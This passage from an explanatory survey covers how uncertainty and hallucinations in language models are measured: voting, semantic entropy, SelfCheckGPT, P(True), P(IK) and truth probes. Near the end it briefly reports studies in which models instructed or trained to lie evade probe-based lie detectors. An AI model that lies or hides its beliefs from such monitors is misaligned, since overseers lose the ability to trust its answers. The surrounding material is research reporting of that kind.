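3. Return the answer that occurs most often.

One of their problems describes a 60-mile bike trip with one stop after 20 miles and a second 15 miles before the end, and asks for the distance between the stops. With greedy decoding, Google's model PaLM subtracted 20 from 60 and answered 40. Two sampled chains reached the correct answer, 25, one by subtracting both 20 and 15 from 60, and the other by placing the second stop at mile 45 and subtracting 20.

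The table gives accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, and on StrategyQA, whose yes-or-no questions require several facts.

| Model | GSM8K, greedy | GSM8K, vote of 40 | StrategyQA, greedy | StrategyQA, vote of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UL2, 20 billion parameters | 4.1% | 7.3% | 53.3% | 54.9% |
| LaMDA, 137 billion | 17.1% | 27.7% | 65.4% | 67.8% |
| PaLM, 540 billion | 56.5% | 74.4% | 75.3% | 81.6% |
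| GPT-3 (code-davinci-002) | 60.1% | 78.0% | 73.4% | 79.8% |

Weighting the vote by token probabilities made almost no difference to accuracy. When Wang and colleagues weighted each of PaLM's reasoning chains by its length-normalised probability, accuracy on GSM8K was 74.1%, compared with 74.4% when every chain counted equally. The chains had similar probabilities whether they were right or wrong.

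The share of samples that agreed with the most common answer was highly correlated with accuracy on GSM8K. Wang and colleagues therefore suggested that low agreement could indicate that a model does not know the answer. Others used this share as a confidence signal, including Tian and colleagues in their tests of Llama-2 and Xiong and colleagues (2023), who compared it with stated confidence. The correlation supports using agreement to rank questions by how likely the model is to be right, but it doesn't show that 80% agreement means 80% accuracy.

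The share of samples that agree on an answer can greatly understate how likely that answer is to be right. Suppose that the right answer appears in 40% of a model's samples and six different wrong answers appear in 10% each. The most common answer among 40 samples is then nearly always right, even though only about 40% of the samples give it. Nakkiran and colleagues found this type of underconfidence in base models that reasoned through mathematics problems.

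Suppose a model gives one wrong answer in 50% of its samples and the right answer in 40%. Taking more samples makes the wrong answer more likely to be the most common. An answer's share of the samples estimates how often the model would give that answer again, and this matches the chance that the answer is right only if the model's distribution over answers is calibrated.

### From wordings to meanings

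Voting requires answers that a program can match exactly, such as numbers or option letters. For free text, researchers had to measure spread in some other way. Malinin and Gales (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction*, did so for translation and speech recognition, using entropy at two levels. Token-level entropy measures the spread of the probabilities for the next token. Sequence-level entropy measures the spread over whole outputs, which are far too numerous to list, so they estimated it from $S$ outputs $y^{(s)}$ of lengths $L^{(s)}$:

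$$\hat H = -\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} \frac{1}{L^{(s)}} \ln P(y^{(s)} \mid x)$$

The probabilities came from an ensemble of networks trained separately on the same data, ten for translation and six for speech. Malinin and Gales tested whether the most uncertain outputs were also the worst, on a scale from 0% for an uninformative ranking to 100% for a perfect one. Their best measures of uncertainty scored 66% to 72% on speech and 39% to 46% on translation. They attribute part of the gap to the standard translation score, which penalises a good translation that uses different words from the reference.

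Entropy over strings has the same weakness, since it rises when a model merely varies its wording. Semantic entropy, the method of Kuhn and colleagues, removes that variation in three steps:

1. Sample several answers to the question.
2. Group the answers that mean the same thing. Two answers belong together if each entails the other, which a smaller model, DeBERTa-large, decides. It reads each answer together with the question, because "Paris" alone asserts nothing.
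3. Add up the probabilities within each group $c$, and compute the entropy over the groups.

$$SE(x) = -\sum_c p(c \mid x)\,\ln p(c \mid x)$$

For example, take ten answers with different wordings and equal probabilities of 0.1. Their entropy as strings is ln 10 = 2.30 nats, the unit that goes with the natural logarithm. If six of them share one meaning, three share another and the last stands alone, the groups have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the semantic entropy is

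$$-(0.6 \ln 0.6 + 0.3 \ln 0.3 + 0.1 \ln 0.1) = 0.90$$

The 1.40-nat difference is the uncertainty about wording within the groups. Semantic entropy would be 0 if all ten answers meant the same thing, and would stay at 2.30 if each meant something different.

Entailment in both directions is a strict test. "He was born in Paris" entails "He was born in France", but the reverse doesn't hold, so the two go into separate groups. Kuhn and colleagues labelled 300 answers by hand and found that the classifier was right 92.7% of the time on TriviaQA and 95.5% on CoQA, a set of conversational questions about a passage.

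They tested semantic entropy on OPT, a family of base models from Meta, with 2.7 to 30 billion parameters. They used about 8,000 questions from each dataset and counted an answer as correct if its word sequence overlapped enough with the reference. The largest model, with ten samples per question, gave these results:

| OPT, 30 billion parameters | CoQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 82.3% | 50.6% |
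| Average number of meanings, correctly answered questions | 1.27 | 1.89 |
| Average number of meanings, incorrectly answered questions | 1.77 | 3.89 |
| AUROC of the number of meanings | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| AUROC of semantic entropy | 0.77 | 0.83 |

On TriviaQA, semantic entropy also had a higher AUROC than ordinary entropy, length-normalised entropy and the average word overlap between samples. On CoQA, it had a higher AUROC than these measures at the larger model sizes. It beat P(True) by a wide margin on both datasets, but that comparison is less reliable because Anthropic had run P(True) on a 52-billion-parameter model with 20 examples in the prompt, while Kuhn and colleagues were limited to a 30-billion-parameter model and ten examples.

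On TriviaQA, counting the meanings worked almost as well as computing their entropy. The probabilities mattered more on CoQA, where most questions produced only one or two meanings.

Kuhn and colleagues estimate the entropy by averaging $-\ln p(c)$ over the groups with equal weight. Aichberger, Schweighofer and colleagues (2024), in *Semantically Diverse Language Generation for Uncertainty Estimation in Language Models*, object that this would be valid only if one could sample meanings directly, whereas a model produces strings. They weight each group by its probability, as the definition of entropy requires, and report better results.

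Entropy and the unweighted average can rank the same two distributions in opposite orders. If two meanings have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the entropy is 0.33, compared with 0.69 for an even split. The unweighted average is 1.20 for the first case and 0.69 for the even split, so the more concentrated distribution gets the higher uncertainty score.

### Methods that need only text

Semantic entropy as Kuhn and colleagues computed it uses the model's token probabilities. Lin, Trivedi and Sun (2023), in *Generating with Confidence*, developed measures that use only the sampled answers. Their measures also allow two answers to be partly similar in meaning, rather than treating them as either the same or different. For example, "Olympia" and "Greece" are related but different answers to a question about which city had Zeus as its patron.

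Their method builds a similarity graph. Each of $m$ answers is a node, and the link $w_{ij}$ between answers $i$ and $j$ is the probability of entailment, averaged over both directions. The confidence in answer $j$ is its average similarity to all the answers, itself included:

$$C_{\text{Deg}}(x, s_j) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} w_{ij}$$

The uncertainty of the question is 1 minus the average of these confidences. If the ten answers of the earlier example have links of 1 within a group and 0 between groups, the answers in the three groups have confidences of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The uncertainty is then 1 − (0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01) = 0.54. Another measure, computed from the eigenvalues of a matrix derived from the graph, equals 3 here, the number of groups. With partial similarities, it can fall between whole numbers.

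A separate confidence for each answer is useful because entropy has only one value per question. In the example, semantic entropy is 0.90 whether the user receives the majority answer or the isolated one.

Lin, Trivedi and Sun sampled 20 answers per question from OPT, LLaMA, Llama 2 and GPT-3.5. The questions came from TriviaQA, CoQA and Natural Questions, the last of which is a harder set of factual questions. GPT-3.5 graded the answers, and people who checked its grades found them about 95% accurate. To score a measure of uncertainty, the researchers discarded the most uncertain questions step by step and averaged the model's accuracy on the questions left at each step. Discarding questions at random gives a score equal to the model's ordinary accuracy, and discarding them in the best possible order gives the maximum score.

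| Average accuracy as uncertain questions are discarded | TriviaQA, LLaMA | TriviaQA, Llama 2 | CoQA, Llama 2 | Natural Questions, Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 61.2 | 76.2 | 78.7 | 44.1 |
| P(True) | 65.0 | 82.5 | 79.9 | 44.3 |
| Number of meanings | 78.8 | 91.4 | 83.7 | 57.6 |
| Semantic entropy | 79.2 | 94.0 | 89.3 | 62.4 |
| Average similarity in the graph | 85.3 | 93.1 | 90.2 | 63.4 |
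| Best possible order | 87.0 | 96.5 | 96.9 | 77.6 |

The graph matched or beat semantic entropy in three of these four columns, without access to token probabilities. For LLaMA on TriviaQA, keeping only the half of questions with the lowest uncertainty raised accuracy from 62% to around 90%. On Natural Questions, ranking questions by uncertainty still did much worse than the best possible ranking.

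The choice of similarity measure mattered more than the quantity computed from the graph. One alternative to entailment was to count two answers as similar whenever neither contradicted the other. Asked why the plague that struck Athens was so devastating, a model gave answers such as "a large flock of birds" and "Soldiers returning from battle". Few of the answers contradicted each other, so this measure indicated low uncertainty even though most of them were poor. Measuring similarity by entailment correctly indicated high uncertainty.

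A long response needs a different approach, because it can mix true and false statements. Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, check a response one sentence at a time. They generate a main response, sample $N$ further responses to the same prompt, and test whether each of these supports sentence $i$. In the most accurate version, a language model answers this question with yes or no:

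$$S(i) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} x_i^n$$

Here $x_i^n$ is 0 if sample $n$ supports the sentence, 1 if it does not, and 0.5 if the reply is neither yes nor no. A high score suggests a made-up sentence. Four other versions replace the yes-or-no question with cheaper comparisons:

- BERTScore compares the sentence with the most similar sentence in each sample.
- Question answering turns the sentence into multiple-choice questions and checks whether the samples lead to the same answers.
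- Word counts look for the token in the sentence that is rarest across the samples.
- An entailment model estimates the probability that a sample contradicts the sentence.

To test them, Manakul and colleagues had GPT-3 write 238 Wikipedia-style passages, mostly about people, and labelled all 1,908 sentences by hand. Of these sentences, 27% were accurate, 33% contained some error and 40% were entirely made up. The table below shows how each version performed with 20 samples per passage. The first two columns give the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high when a detector finds many sentences of the chosen kind with few false alarms.

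| Basis of the score | Finding false sentences | Finding accurate sentences | Correlation with human scores for whole passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 73.0 | 27.0 | – |
| GPT-3's average token probability | 83.2 | 54.0 | 0.57 |
| BERTScore | 82.0 | 44.2 | 0.58 |
| Question answering | 84.3 | 48.1 | 0.61 |
| Word counts | 85.6 | 58.5 | 0.65 |
| Entailment model | 92.5 | 66.1 | 0.74 |
| Yes-or-no question | 93.4 | 67.1 | 0.78 |

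The two best versions clearly beat GPT-3's own probabilities, but BERTScore and question answering did worse than those probabilities at finding accurate sentences. The scores for false sentences look high partly because 73% of the sentences were false. LLaMA's probabilities were a poor substitute for GPT-3's, with a correlation of at most 0.36 with the human scores.

### Repeated mistakes

A model that makes the same mistake in every sample looks certain under all of these methods. Lin, Trivedi and Sun warn that their measures may miss errors the model picked up from its training text. If a false claim is common in that text, the model may repeat it as consistently as a true one.

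Kuhn and colleagues' results give a rough lower limit on how often this happens. On the CoQA questions that OPT answered incorrectly, the ten samples had 1.77 meanings on average. If a share $s$ of these questions had one meaning and the rest had at least two, the average must be at least $s + 2(1-s) = 2 - s$, so $s$ is at least 0.23. All ten samples therefore agreed on at least 23% of the questions OPT got wrong. The true rate of repeated mistakes could be somewhat lower, because grading by word overlap marks some correct answers as wrong, and the entailment model sometimes groups answers that differ. The average for TriviaQA, 3.89, is too high to give a lower limit.

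No agreement threshold can remove wrong answers that the model gives in every sample. Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It gives 60 correct answers with full agreement, 10 wrong answers with full agreement and 30 wrong answers with scattered samples. A user who accepts only answers with full agreement still gets 10 wrong ones among 70, although the AUROC of 0.875 looks good. Drawing more samples would not help.

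Newer models trained on human preferences may be more prone to agreeing on wrong answers. Nakkiran and colleagues found that many instruction-trained models were overconfident, meaning that their samples agreed more often than they were right. Tian and colleagues also found that agreement was an especially poor guide to correctness when a Llama-2 chat model answered TruthfulQA questions, which test common misconceptions.

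Checking answers against an outside source can catch some repeated mistakes. When Manakul and colleagues checked GPT-3's sentences against the opening paragraph of the real Wikipedia article instead of against its other samples, the correlation with human scores rose from 0.78 to 0.86. The improvement was larger on the harder task of finding made-up sentences in passages that were not wholly invented, from 53.2 to 65.3. Catching repeated mistakes probably explains part of this gain, but the samples also vary in ways unrelated to truth.

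Comparing separately trained models may help too. Malinin and Gales gave French sentences to their English-to-German translation models, which copied the French into the output with high confidence. Total uncertainty was lower for the French input than for ordinary English, so it detected the French with an AUROC of only 0.19 to 0.27. When they instead measured how much the ten models disagreed about the probability of the output, the AUROC rose to as much as 0.81, because all the models tended towards the same mistake but to different degrees. Kuhn and colleagues considered ensembles too expensive for large language models, since each member needs its own training run.

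### Questions with several right answers

Agreement can also be low when none of the answers is wrong. Lin, Trivedi and Sun (2023) give the example of asking when the Philadelphia Eagles won their latest Super Bowl. Both 2017 and 2018 are defensible, because the game took place in February 2018 but belonged to the 2017 season. A model that gives each answer half the time has a semantic entropy of ln 2 ≈ 0.69, the same as if it chose at random between a right answer and a wrong one.

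Statisticians distinguish uncertainty in the question itself from uncertainty due to a lack of knowledge. An ensemble of models can partly separate them. If every model divides its probability equally between 2017 and 2018, the models agree with one another, and the uncertainty probably comes from the question. If half the models put nearly all their probability on one year and half on the other, the uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge. The average distribution is the same in both cases. Repeated answers from a single model show only its overall spread, so a user has to word the question precisely or compare agreement only across questions that are about equally open.

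### What the *Nature* study claims

In 2024 the group behind semantic entropy published a larger study in *Nature*, *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) limit their claim to what they call confabulations, false outputs that are also arbitrary. In a blog post with the same title, the group (OATML, 2024) explains that "hallucination" has come to cover almost every way of being wrong, although the errors need not share a mechanism. A false belief absorbed from the training text is wrong but not arbitrary, so the study does not target it.

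Farquhar also said in the University of Oxford's announcement (2024) that semantic entropy will not catch consistent mistakes, and he considered confident, systematic failures the most dangerous kind. According to the medical review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, the study covered both short answers and long texts, and semantic entropy detected errors better than token-level confidence did. The review recommends it as a safety gate for clinical use. Consistent mistakes matter a great deal in that setting, because a model that has learned outdated medical advice may repeat it every time.

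### How many samples are enough?

Ten samples take about ten times as much computing as one answer, but a small number of samples gives most of the benefit. Wang and colleagues found that five or ten chains of reasoning usually achieve most of the gain in accuracy. For UL2 on AQuA, a set of algebra problems, average accuracy was 19.7% with one sample, 24.9% with five and 25.3% with ten. Lin, Trivedi and Sun found that three samples were enough for a useful ranking of TriviaQA questions.

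Small samples are less reliable for any single question. If a model gives one meaning 80% of the time and another 20% of the time, three samples all agree in 52% of cases and ten samples in 11%. A user with three samples would often see full agreement where the model is divided. A ranking by agreement can still be good when averaged over thousands of questions.

Comparing the answers usually adds little computation. Ten answers form at most 45 pairs, and the entailment model that compares them is far smaller than the model that wrote them. But the best version of SelfCheckGPT calls a large language model for every combination of sentence and sample, which makes 160 calls for a passage of eight sentences and 20 samples. Manakul and colleagues found that using only four samples, which takes 32 calls, lowered the correlation with human scores only from 0.783 to 0.765.

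How much each sample adds depends on the sampling temperature. At a temperature of 0 all the samples are identical, so their agreement carries no information. High temperatures produce varied but less accurate answers. Kuhn and colleagues obtained their best AUROC on TriviaQA at 0.5. Anthropic's researchers had tested ordinary entropy at 1.0, which probably made entropy look worse than it was.

Aichberger and colleagues try to get more from each sample by searching for alternative answers instead of relying on repeated sampling to produce them. In the sentence "Albert Einstein proposed the theory of relativity", replacing "proposed" with "introduced" hardly changes the meaning, but replacing "Einstein" with "Schweitzer" does. Their method uses the entailment model to find the tokens whose replacement would change the meaning most. It then substitutes an alternative that the language model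 considers fairly likely and has the language model finish the sentence.

Such a search finds unusual answers more often than ordinary sampling would, so each one has to count for less. The method weights each answer by $p/q$, where $p$ is the model's own probability of the answer and $q$ is its probability under the search. Aichberger and colleagues report that the method detects errors better than earlier methods and takes less computation. However, it is a more efficient way to estimate the same entropy, so the estimate should still be low when the model gives a wrong answer high probability.

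### Predicting semantic entropy from one pass

Yarin Gal, the senior researcher on the *Nature* study, argued in another University of Oxford announcement that the extra computation is worth it where reliability matters. A service that answers millions of questions would still benefit from a method that needs less computation. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) proposes predicting semantic entropy from a single answer. While a language model processes text, it represents each token as long lists of numbers, called hidden states. A linear probe takes a weighted sum of these numbers. Researchers first compute semantic entropy for many questions by sampling, then choose the weights so that the probe reproduces it. After that, a new question requires no extra samples.

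The probes could detect semantic uncertainty before the model had written its first token, which fits Nakkiran and colleagues' later conjecture about calibration over meanings. They worked better on new kinds of questions than probes trained directly to predict whether an answer was correct. They can also be trained without knowing the correct answers, because semantic entropy is computed from the samples alone. For the same reason, a probe should give a low uncertainty score to a mistake that the model would repeat in every sample.

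*SEReDeEP* (2025) builds such probes into a detector for systems that look up documents before they answer. It reports, citing earlier work on probes, that replacing full semantic entropy with a probe lowers precision by about 10%.

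## Can a model judge whether it knows the answer?

Agreement among a model's repeated answers is a poor guide to correctness when a question has many right answers. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* reports this problem on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. As Anthropic's models grew, the spread of their answers became a worse predictor of success, because the larger models solved harder problems but often wrote several different programs that all worked. The researchers also had the models judge themselves in two ways, by estimating the probability that a finished answer is correct, called P(True), and the probability that they know the answer before proposing one, called P(IK).

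### Asking about a finished answer

P(True) takes three steps:

1. Sample an answer from the model, for example "George Washington was the first president".
2. Put the question and this proposed answer into a new prompt, which asks whether the proposed answer is "(A) True" or "(B) False".
3. Read off the probability that the model gives to "(A)".

The researchers tried this on trivia, arithmetic, GSM8K, HumanEval and LAMBADA, a set of passages with a missing word. When the prompt contained no examples from the task, P(True) was poorly calibrated and mostly close to 50%. (The prompt behind the published plots was not quite bare, since it included six fixed examples that the researchers had written themselves.)

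The largest model had been well calibrated when it judged answer options from existing tests. Its own answers may be harder to judge because they are the ones it rates as plausible, whether right or wrong. This explanation fits another result, that models of every size were better at telling right answers from wrong ones when the answers came from a small model than when they came from a large one.

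Scores near 50% can still rank answers well. Adding 20 examples from the task improved calibration more than AUROC. The examples may help by showing the model roughly how often answers to such questions are right.

Showing the model more of its own answers also helped. The prompt listed five sampled answers as "brainstormed ideas" and then asked about one of them, so the model could compare it with the others and see whether it recurred. P(True) improved clearly on trivia, arithmetic and LAMBADA, but less on HumanEval and GSM8K, where each answer is a whole program or a worked solution.

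When Anthropic's 52-billion-parameter model put the probability that its answer was true, or P(True), above 0.5, that answer was far more likely to be right than its answers in general. The difference grew with model size, which suggests that as models get larger, they improve faster at checking answers than at producing them.

Open models gave weaker results two years later. In *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024) tested Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral models on a version of MMLU without answer options. They asked each model to judge whether its answers were true or false, without giving it examples. Calibration was poor and no better in the more accurate models, while AUROC rose only slightly with accuracy. These results agree with Anthropic's for prompts without examples, but the study didn't test the 20-example version.

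### Predicting success from the question alone

To train P(IK), the Anthropic researchers sampled 30 answers to each question. A question with 20 right answers and 10 wrong ones entered the training set 30 times, 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with "I don't know". They added an output head to the network, a small component that turns the hidden state at the last token of the question into a single probability $p$. Then they trained the head together with the whole model. For the question above, the training loss is

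$$-20 \ln p - 10 \ln(1-p)$$

which is lowest at $p = 2/3$, the share of right answers. P(IK) is therefore an estimate of how often the model succeeds, and success need not involve knowledge. A model that names a random number between 1 and 100 when asked for a composite one will be right about three times in four.

The researchers first trained P(IK) only on TriviaQA and then on four tasks together: TriviaQA, arithmetic, LAMBADA and writing Python functions. They never trained it on GSM8K. The table gives results for the 52-billion-parameter model. A question counts as known if more than half of the sampled answers were right.

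| Test task | AUROC, trained on TriviaQA | AUROC, trained on all but GSM8K | Brier score, trained on TriviaQA | Brier score, trained on all but GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| LAMBADA | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

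P(IK), the model's estimate of the probability that it knows the answer, was well calibrated on new trivia questions. On other tasks, the model trained only on trivia was better than chance at ranking questions it could answer above those it couldn't, but its probabilities were often far off. On LAMBADA it gave nearly every question a low probability, and its Brier score was 0.431, much worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always answering 0.5. It ranked arithmetic questions even better than trivia questions, yet further training cut its Brier score on arithmetic from 0.194 to 0.042, so the main fault had been poor calibration.

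Most of the improvement in the table shows only that training on a task helps with that task. The exception is GSM8K, an unfamiliar task on which more varied training raised AUROC from 0.624 to 0.752. Calibration there also improved, although the model went from mostly underconfident to overconfident.

P(IK) responded sensibly to material added to the prompt, although its training had included nothing of the kind. It was 18% for a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, and rose to 78% when a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame came before the question. Hints for GSM8K problems also raised P(IK), and fuller hints raised it more. Hints that led to a wrong answer still raised it, but by less, and hints from unrelated problems lowered it.

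Later researchers have predicted success from the question without retraining the model. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes on models' hidden states after the models had read the question, using three families of open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Probes trained on trivia also predicted success on other sets of factual questions, and did so better than the models' stated confidence. When a model replied "I don't know", the probe's score tended to be low.

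Transfer between different kinds of task is a harder test. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports that linear classifiers that separate right from wrong answers on one task fail on others. This agrees with the weak transfer from trivia to LAMBADA in 2022. The two 2025 results are compatible if factual questions from different datasets are more like one another than like other tasks.

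A model can also rate a question's difficulty without being trained to, but the ratings are not very informative. In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), an experiment with a graduate economics exam, models rated the difficulty of each task from 1 to 10 without solving it. They rated the very hardest tasks as hard, but for the rest, their ratings were barely related to how often they succeeded.

### Looking for truth in the hidden states

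P(True) and P(IK) both depend on what a model outputs, either in its ordinary vocabulary or through an added head. Other researchers look for information about truth in the hidden states of an unchanged model. They argue that these states may contain this information even when the model's text is false, for instance because the model is imitating a common misconception.

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, looked for it without using any correct answers. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), turns each yes-or-no question into two statements, one that answers "Yes" and one that answers "No". It records the hidden state for each. All the "Yes" statements share a feature that has nothing to do with truth, namely the word "Yes", so the method subtracts the average "Yes" state from each of them, and likewise for "No".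 A linear probe then turns the two states into probabilities $p^+$ and $p^-$ that the statements are true. Training minimises the average over all pairs of

$$\bigl[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\bigr]^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

The first term requires the two probabilities to add up to 1, because exactly one statement is true. Assigning 0.5 to every statement would satisfy it, so the second term penalises probabilities near 0.5. A pair at 0.5 and 0.5 has a loss of 0.25, a pair at 0.6 and 0.4 has 0.16, and one at 0.99 and 0.01 has 0.0001.

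Burns and colleagues tested CCS on ten datasets, including film reviews, topic classification and common-sense questions. Averaged over five models, CCS was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after a correction for any bias towards one option. A probe trained with the correct answers reached 83.7%, so the hidden states held much more usable information than CCS extracted. The CCS figure is slightly inflated because the loss doesn't determine which end of the scale means "true", and the researchers used whichever reading gave the higher accuracy.

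One test of the CCS probe put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. This lowered the accuracy of UnifiedQA's own answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on the same model went from 82.1% to 83.8%. Such prompts did not mislead most of the other models.

In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained a small neural network to predict from a language model's hidden state whether a statement was true. They compiled 6,084 statements labeled true or false, such as "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1", on six topics and fed them to OPT with 6.7 billion parameters and Llama 2 with 7 billion. They trained the network on five topics and tested it on the sixth, to prevent it from merely learning the facts of one topic.

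The probe's average accuracy at the best layer was 71% for OPT and 83% for Llama 2. Asking OPT directly, with a few labelled statements in the prompt, gave about 54%, hardly better than guessing. The best layer was the 20th for OPT and the 16th for Llama 2. A user would have to choose a layer before seeing the test results, so part of the probe's lead could come from reporting the best one, though even OPT's worst layer averaged 64%.

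Most of these statements came from tables of facts, not from a language model. On 245 sentences that OPT had generated, the probe's accuracy was at most 64%. It classified too many of them as true, and a stricter threshold, fitted on some of the sentences, raised accuracy to 71%. GPT-4 was more accurate than the probe of OPT's hidden states. When asked whether each sentence was true, it was right 84% of the time.

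### The objection from negation

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, repeated both experiments on the 30-billion-parameter LLaMA. They also checked whether inserting the word "not" into a statement reversed a probe's classification, as it should if the probe detects truth.

Probes like Azaria and Mitchell's classified scientific facts with 81% to 83% accuracy. On negated facts, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to between 37% and 41%. That is worse than guessing, as would happen if the probes largely ignored the negation. When Levinstein and Herrmann then added the original facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training set, accuracy on the negated facts reached only 53% to 60%.

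CCS did no better, scoring between 50% and 57% on pairs of a simple statement and its negation, where 50% is the lowest possible score. In the last layer, the probe gave affirmative statements an average probability of 0.968 and negated ones 0.035, although about half of each group were true. It had learned to detect negation, which also satisfies the loss. Subtracting the averages should have removed this feature but did not.

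Better training data can solve part of the problem. *Truth is Universal* (2024) points out that Azaria and Mitchell had trained only on affirmative statements. Its classifier separates simple true and false statements with 94% accuracy, according to a post on the same work. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) identifies an assumption in CCS that is harder to fix. CCS assumes that knowledge is the most prominent feature left once the difference between the two prompt wordings is removed, but that feature may be something else.

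Levinstein and Herrmann also have an argument that no single dataset can answer. Researchers can label only statements whose truth they are sure of, and most of those are also widely believed and easy to look up. A probe that detects "true and commonly believed" would score just as well on them. Consistency doesn't help either. If $P(x)$ says that statement $x$ is commonly believed, then

$$\Pr(x \wedge P(x)) + \Pr(\neg x \vee \neg P(x)) = 1$$

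so a probe for "true and commonly believed" can satisfy the first term of the CCS loss as well as a probe for truth can. The difference matters most for popular misconceptions, which a model may also repeat in every sample.

They add that a probe's output need not match the model's own degree of belief. The CCS loss pushes a pair of outputs at 0.6 and 0.4 towards 0.99 and 0.01 however uncertain the model is, so the outputs classify answers but are not calibrated confidences. A probe trained on labels can be calibrated, but it may use information in the hidden states that the model never uses. The difference between the probe's output and the model's belief doesn't matter to someone who only wants to know whether an answer is right, as long as the probe keeps working on new questions.

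Probes still often failed under new conditions in later tests. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had three models play characters with false beliefs, such as conspiracy theorists, and collected 8,916 responses. Many of the eight existing probes they tested failed to flag the falsehoods, especially when the same character gave both right and wrong answers.

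Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, compared four lie detectors, two of them probes. On 31 open models whose prompts instructed them or gave them an incentive to lie, all four detectors worked better with more capable models. On 13 models trained to say the opposite of what they believed, both probes did much worse. Only a judge that read the models' written reasoning still did well, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. That figure is partly an artefact, because Cooney had used the same reasoning to verify what the models believed. Lying is a different problem from being mistaken, so these results bear on honest errors only indirectly.

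### Training on a thousand graded answers

Kapoor and colleagues studied how much of a model needs retraining to get a good confidence signal. They collected about 20,000 answers to questions from 16 datasets, graded them, and trained two kinds of predictor on them. One was a probe in the style of Azaria and Mitchell, which left the model unchanged. The other used LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices to the network and so alters its hidden states with little compute.

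On multiple-choice questions, the probe alone beat untrained methods. For free-text answers, good results required both LoRA and a prompt asking whether the answer is correct, a combination close to P(True) with training. Even when trained only on multiple-choice questions, this combination did better on free-text answers than a probe trained on free text.

About 1,000 graded answers were enough to beat the simpler methods, and gains became smaller after about 5,000. The training needed a penalty for drifting away from the original model's predictions. Adding the penalty reduced average ECE from 29.9% to 10.8% but hardly changed AUROC, which went from 70.2% to 71.6%.

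In a small study, 181 people took an exam while seeing Mistral 7B's answers and a confidence score for each. They relied on the model more when an informative score was high, and mostly ignored random scores. The weakest participants benefited most, but average accuracy changed little.

### Self-knowledge or question difficulty?

A classifier could predict whether a model will answer correctly without any access to what the model knows, just by learning that questions about obscure battles are hard and questions about capital cities are easy. The Anthropic researchers tried to rule this out with two 12-billion-parameter models, A and B, which had the same architecture but different training text. They looked at the trivia questions that only one of the two models answered correctly.

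| Which model answered correctly | Mean P(IK) from A | Mean P(IK) from B |
|---|---|---|
| Only A (650 questions) | 0.463 | 0.409 |
| Only B (826 questions) | 0.408 | 0.477 |

Each model gave the higher P(IK) score to the set of questions it could answer itself. If P(IK) measured only general difficulty, both models should have scored the same set higher. The differences are small, however, at 0.055 and 0.068. They could also arise without self-knowledge, because each classifier learned from its own model's record and may have learned only which topics that model tends to get wrong.

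To separate these explanations, a second experiment trained both models on the same record. The classifier predicted B's successes better when it started from B (AUROC 0.872) than from A (0.846), but it predicted A's successes equally well from either model (0.863). Only the first comparison supports self-knowledge, and it does so weakly.

Kapoor and colleagues found even less sign that a model has special knowledge of its own mistakes. They replaced the answers in their training data with incorrect ones but kept the original grades, so that a model could learn only which questions tend to go wrong. This model did about as well as a probe, but clearly worse than a model trained on the real answers. Question difficulty thus explained much of the ability to predict mistakes, and the rest came from comparing the answer with the question. Another model can make that comparison too. Mistral 7B,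 trained on Llama-2-7B's graded answers, predicted Llama's mistakes better than Llama did.

*Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) reports the same pattern in larger models. When the classifiers saw MMLU questions with their answers, Qwen2.5-72B predicted the correctness of both its own answers and Llama3-70B's better than Llama did. When they saw only the questions, the two models predicted either one's success about equally well, although a model with private knowledge of its own limits should have predicted its own success better than the other model did.

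*Masked by Consensus* (2026) argues that such comparisons can hide self-knowledge. Suppose two models succeed or fail together on 90% of questions. A classifier that perfectly predicts the second model's success is then right about the first 90% of the time, without any access to the first model. An advantage from self-knowledge could appear only on the remaining 10%, and averaging over all questions would dilute it. The informative questions are therefore those where one model succeeds and the other fails, and the small differences Anthropic found in 2022 came from such questions.

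Comparing several answers by one model to the same question holds difficulty constant. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) uses this design with Ouro, a model that passes text through the same layers several times. A probe read the hidden states before Ouro had stated its answer and tried to predict which option it would choose. For 155 wrong answers, the probe picked the correct option 70% of the time and the option Ouro chose only 17% of the time. When two answers to one question ended in different options, the probe matched each answer's own option 54% of the time, which is no better than chance. The probe had found mostly information about the question in the hidden states, and little about the mistake Ouro was about to make.

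## Can a model be trained to state its confidence in words?

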